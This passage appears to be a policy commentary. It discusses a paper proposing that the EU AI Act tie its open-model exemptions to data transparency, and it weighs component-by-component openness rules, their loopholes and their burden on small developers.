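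In an August 2025 draft, Nobel and colleagues criticised the AI Act for relaxing its rules on open models without demanding transparent datasets in return. The criticism is mostly fair. Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training content, but this discloses far less than the dataset itself would. The Act could offer its exemption only to developers who publish their data or let an independent auditor inspect it.

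The proposal has two weaknesses. Components are often more dangerous together than apart, as a public corpus and a published safety filter are. The published article has a section on how such dependencies complicate the trade-offs. The boundaries between components are also blurred, since a late checkpoint is almost the finished model, and a large set of a model's answers can be used to distill much of its ability into another model.

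Companies could exploit separate rules by releasing whatever they least mind sharing, much as Nemotron's openness score rose without any new access to its data. Eight sets of rules would also be much harder for a project with ten staff to follow than for a large company.

Nobel and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about how ready the idea is. They promised policymakers a "playbook" in the draft but offer a "research agenda" in the published version. A regulator could start with just two components, safety tests before weights are released and an inspectable account of the data. Current rules leave the largest gaps in these two areas, and neither component would stop a group like Marin from publishing its logs.
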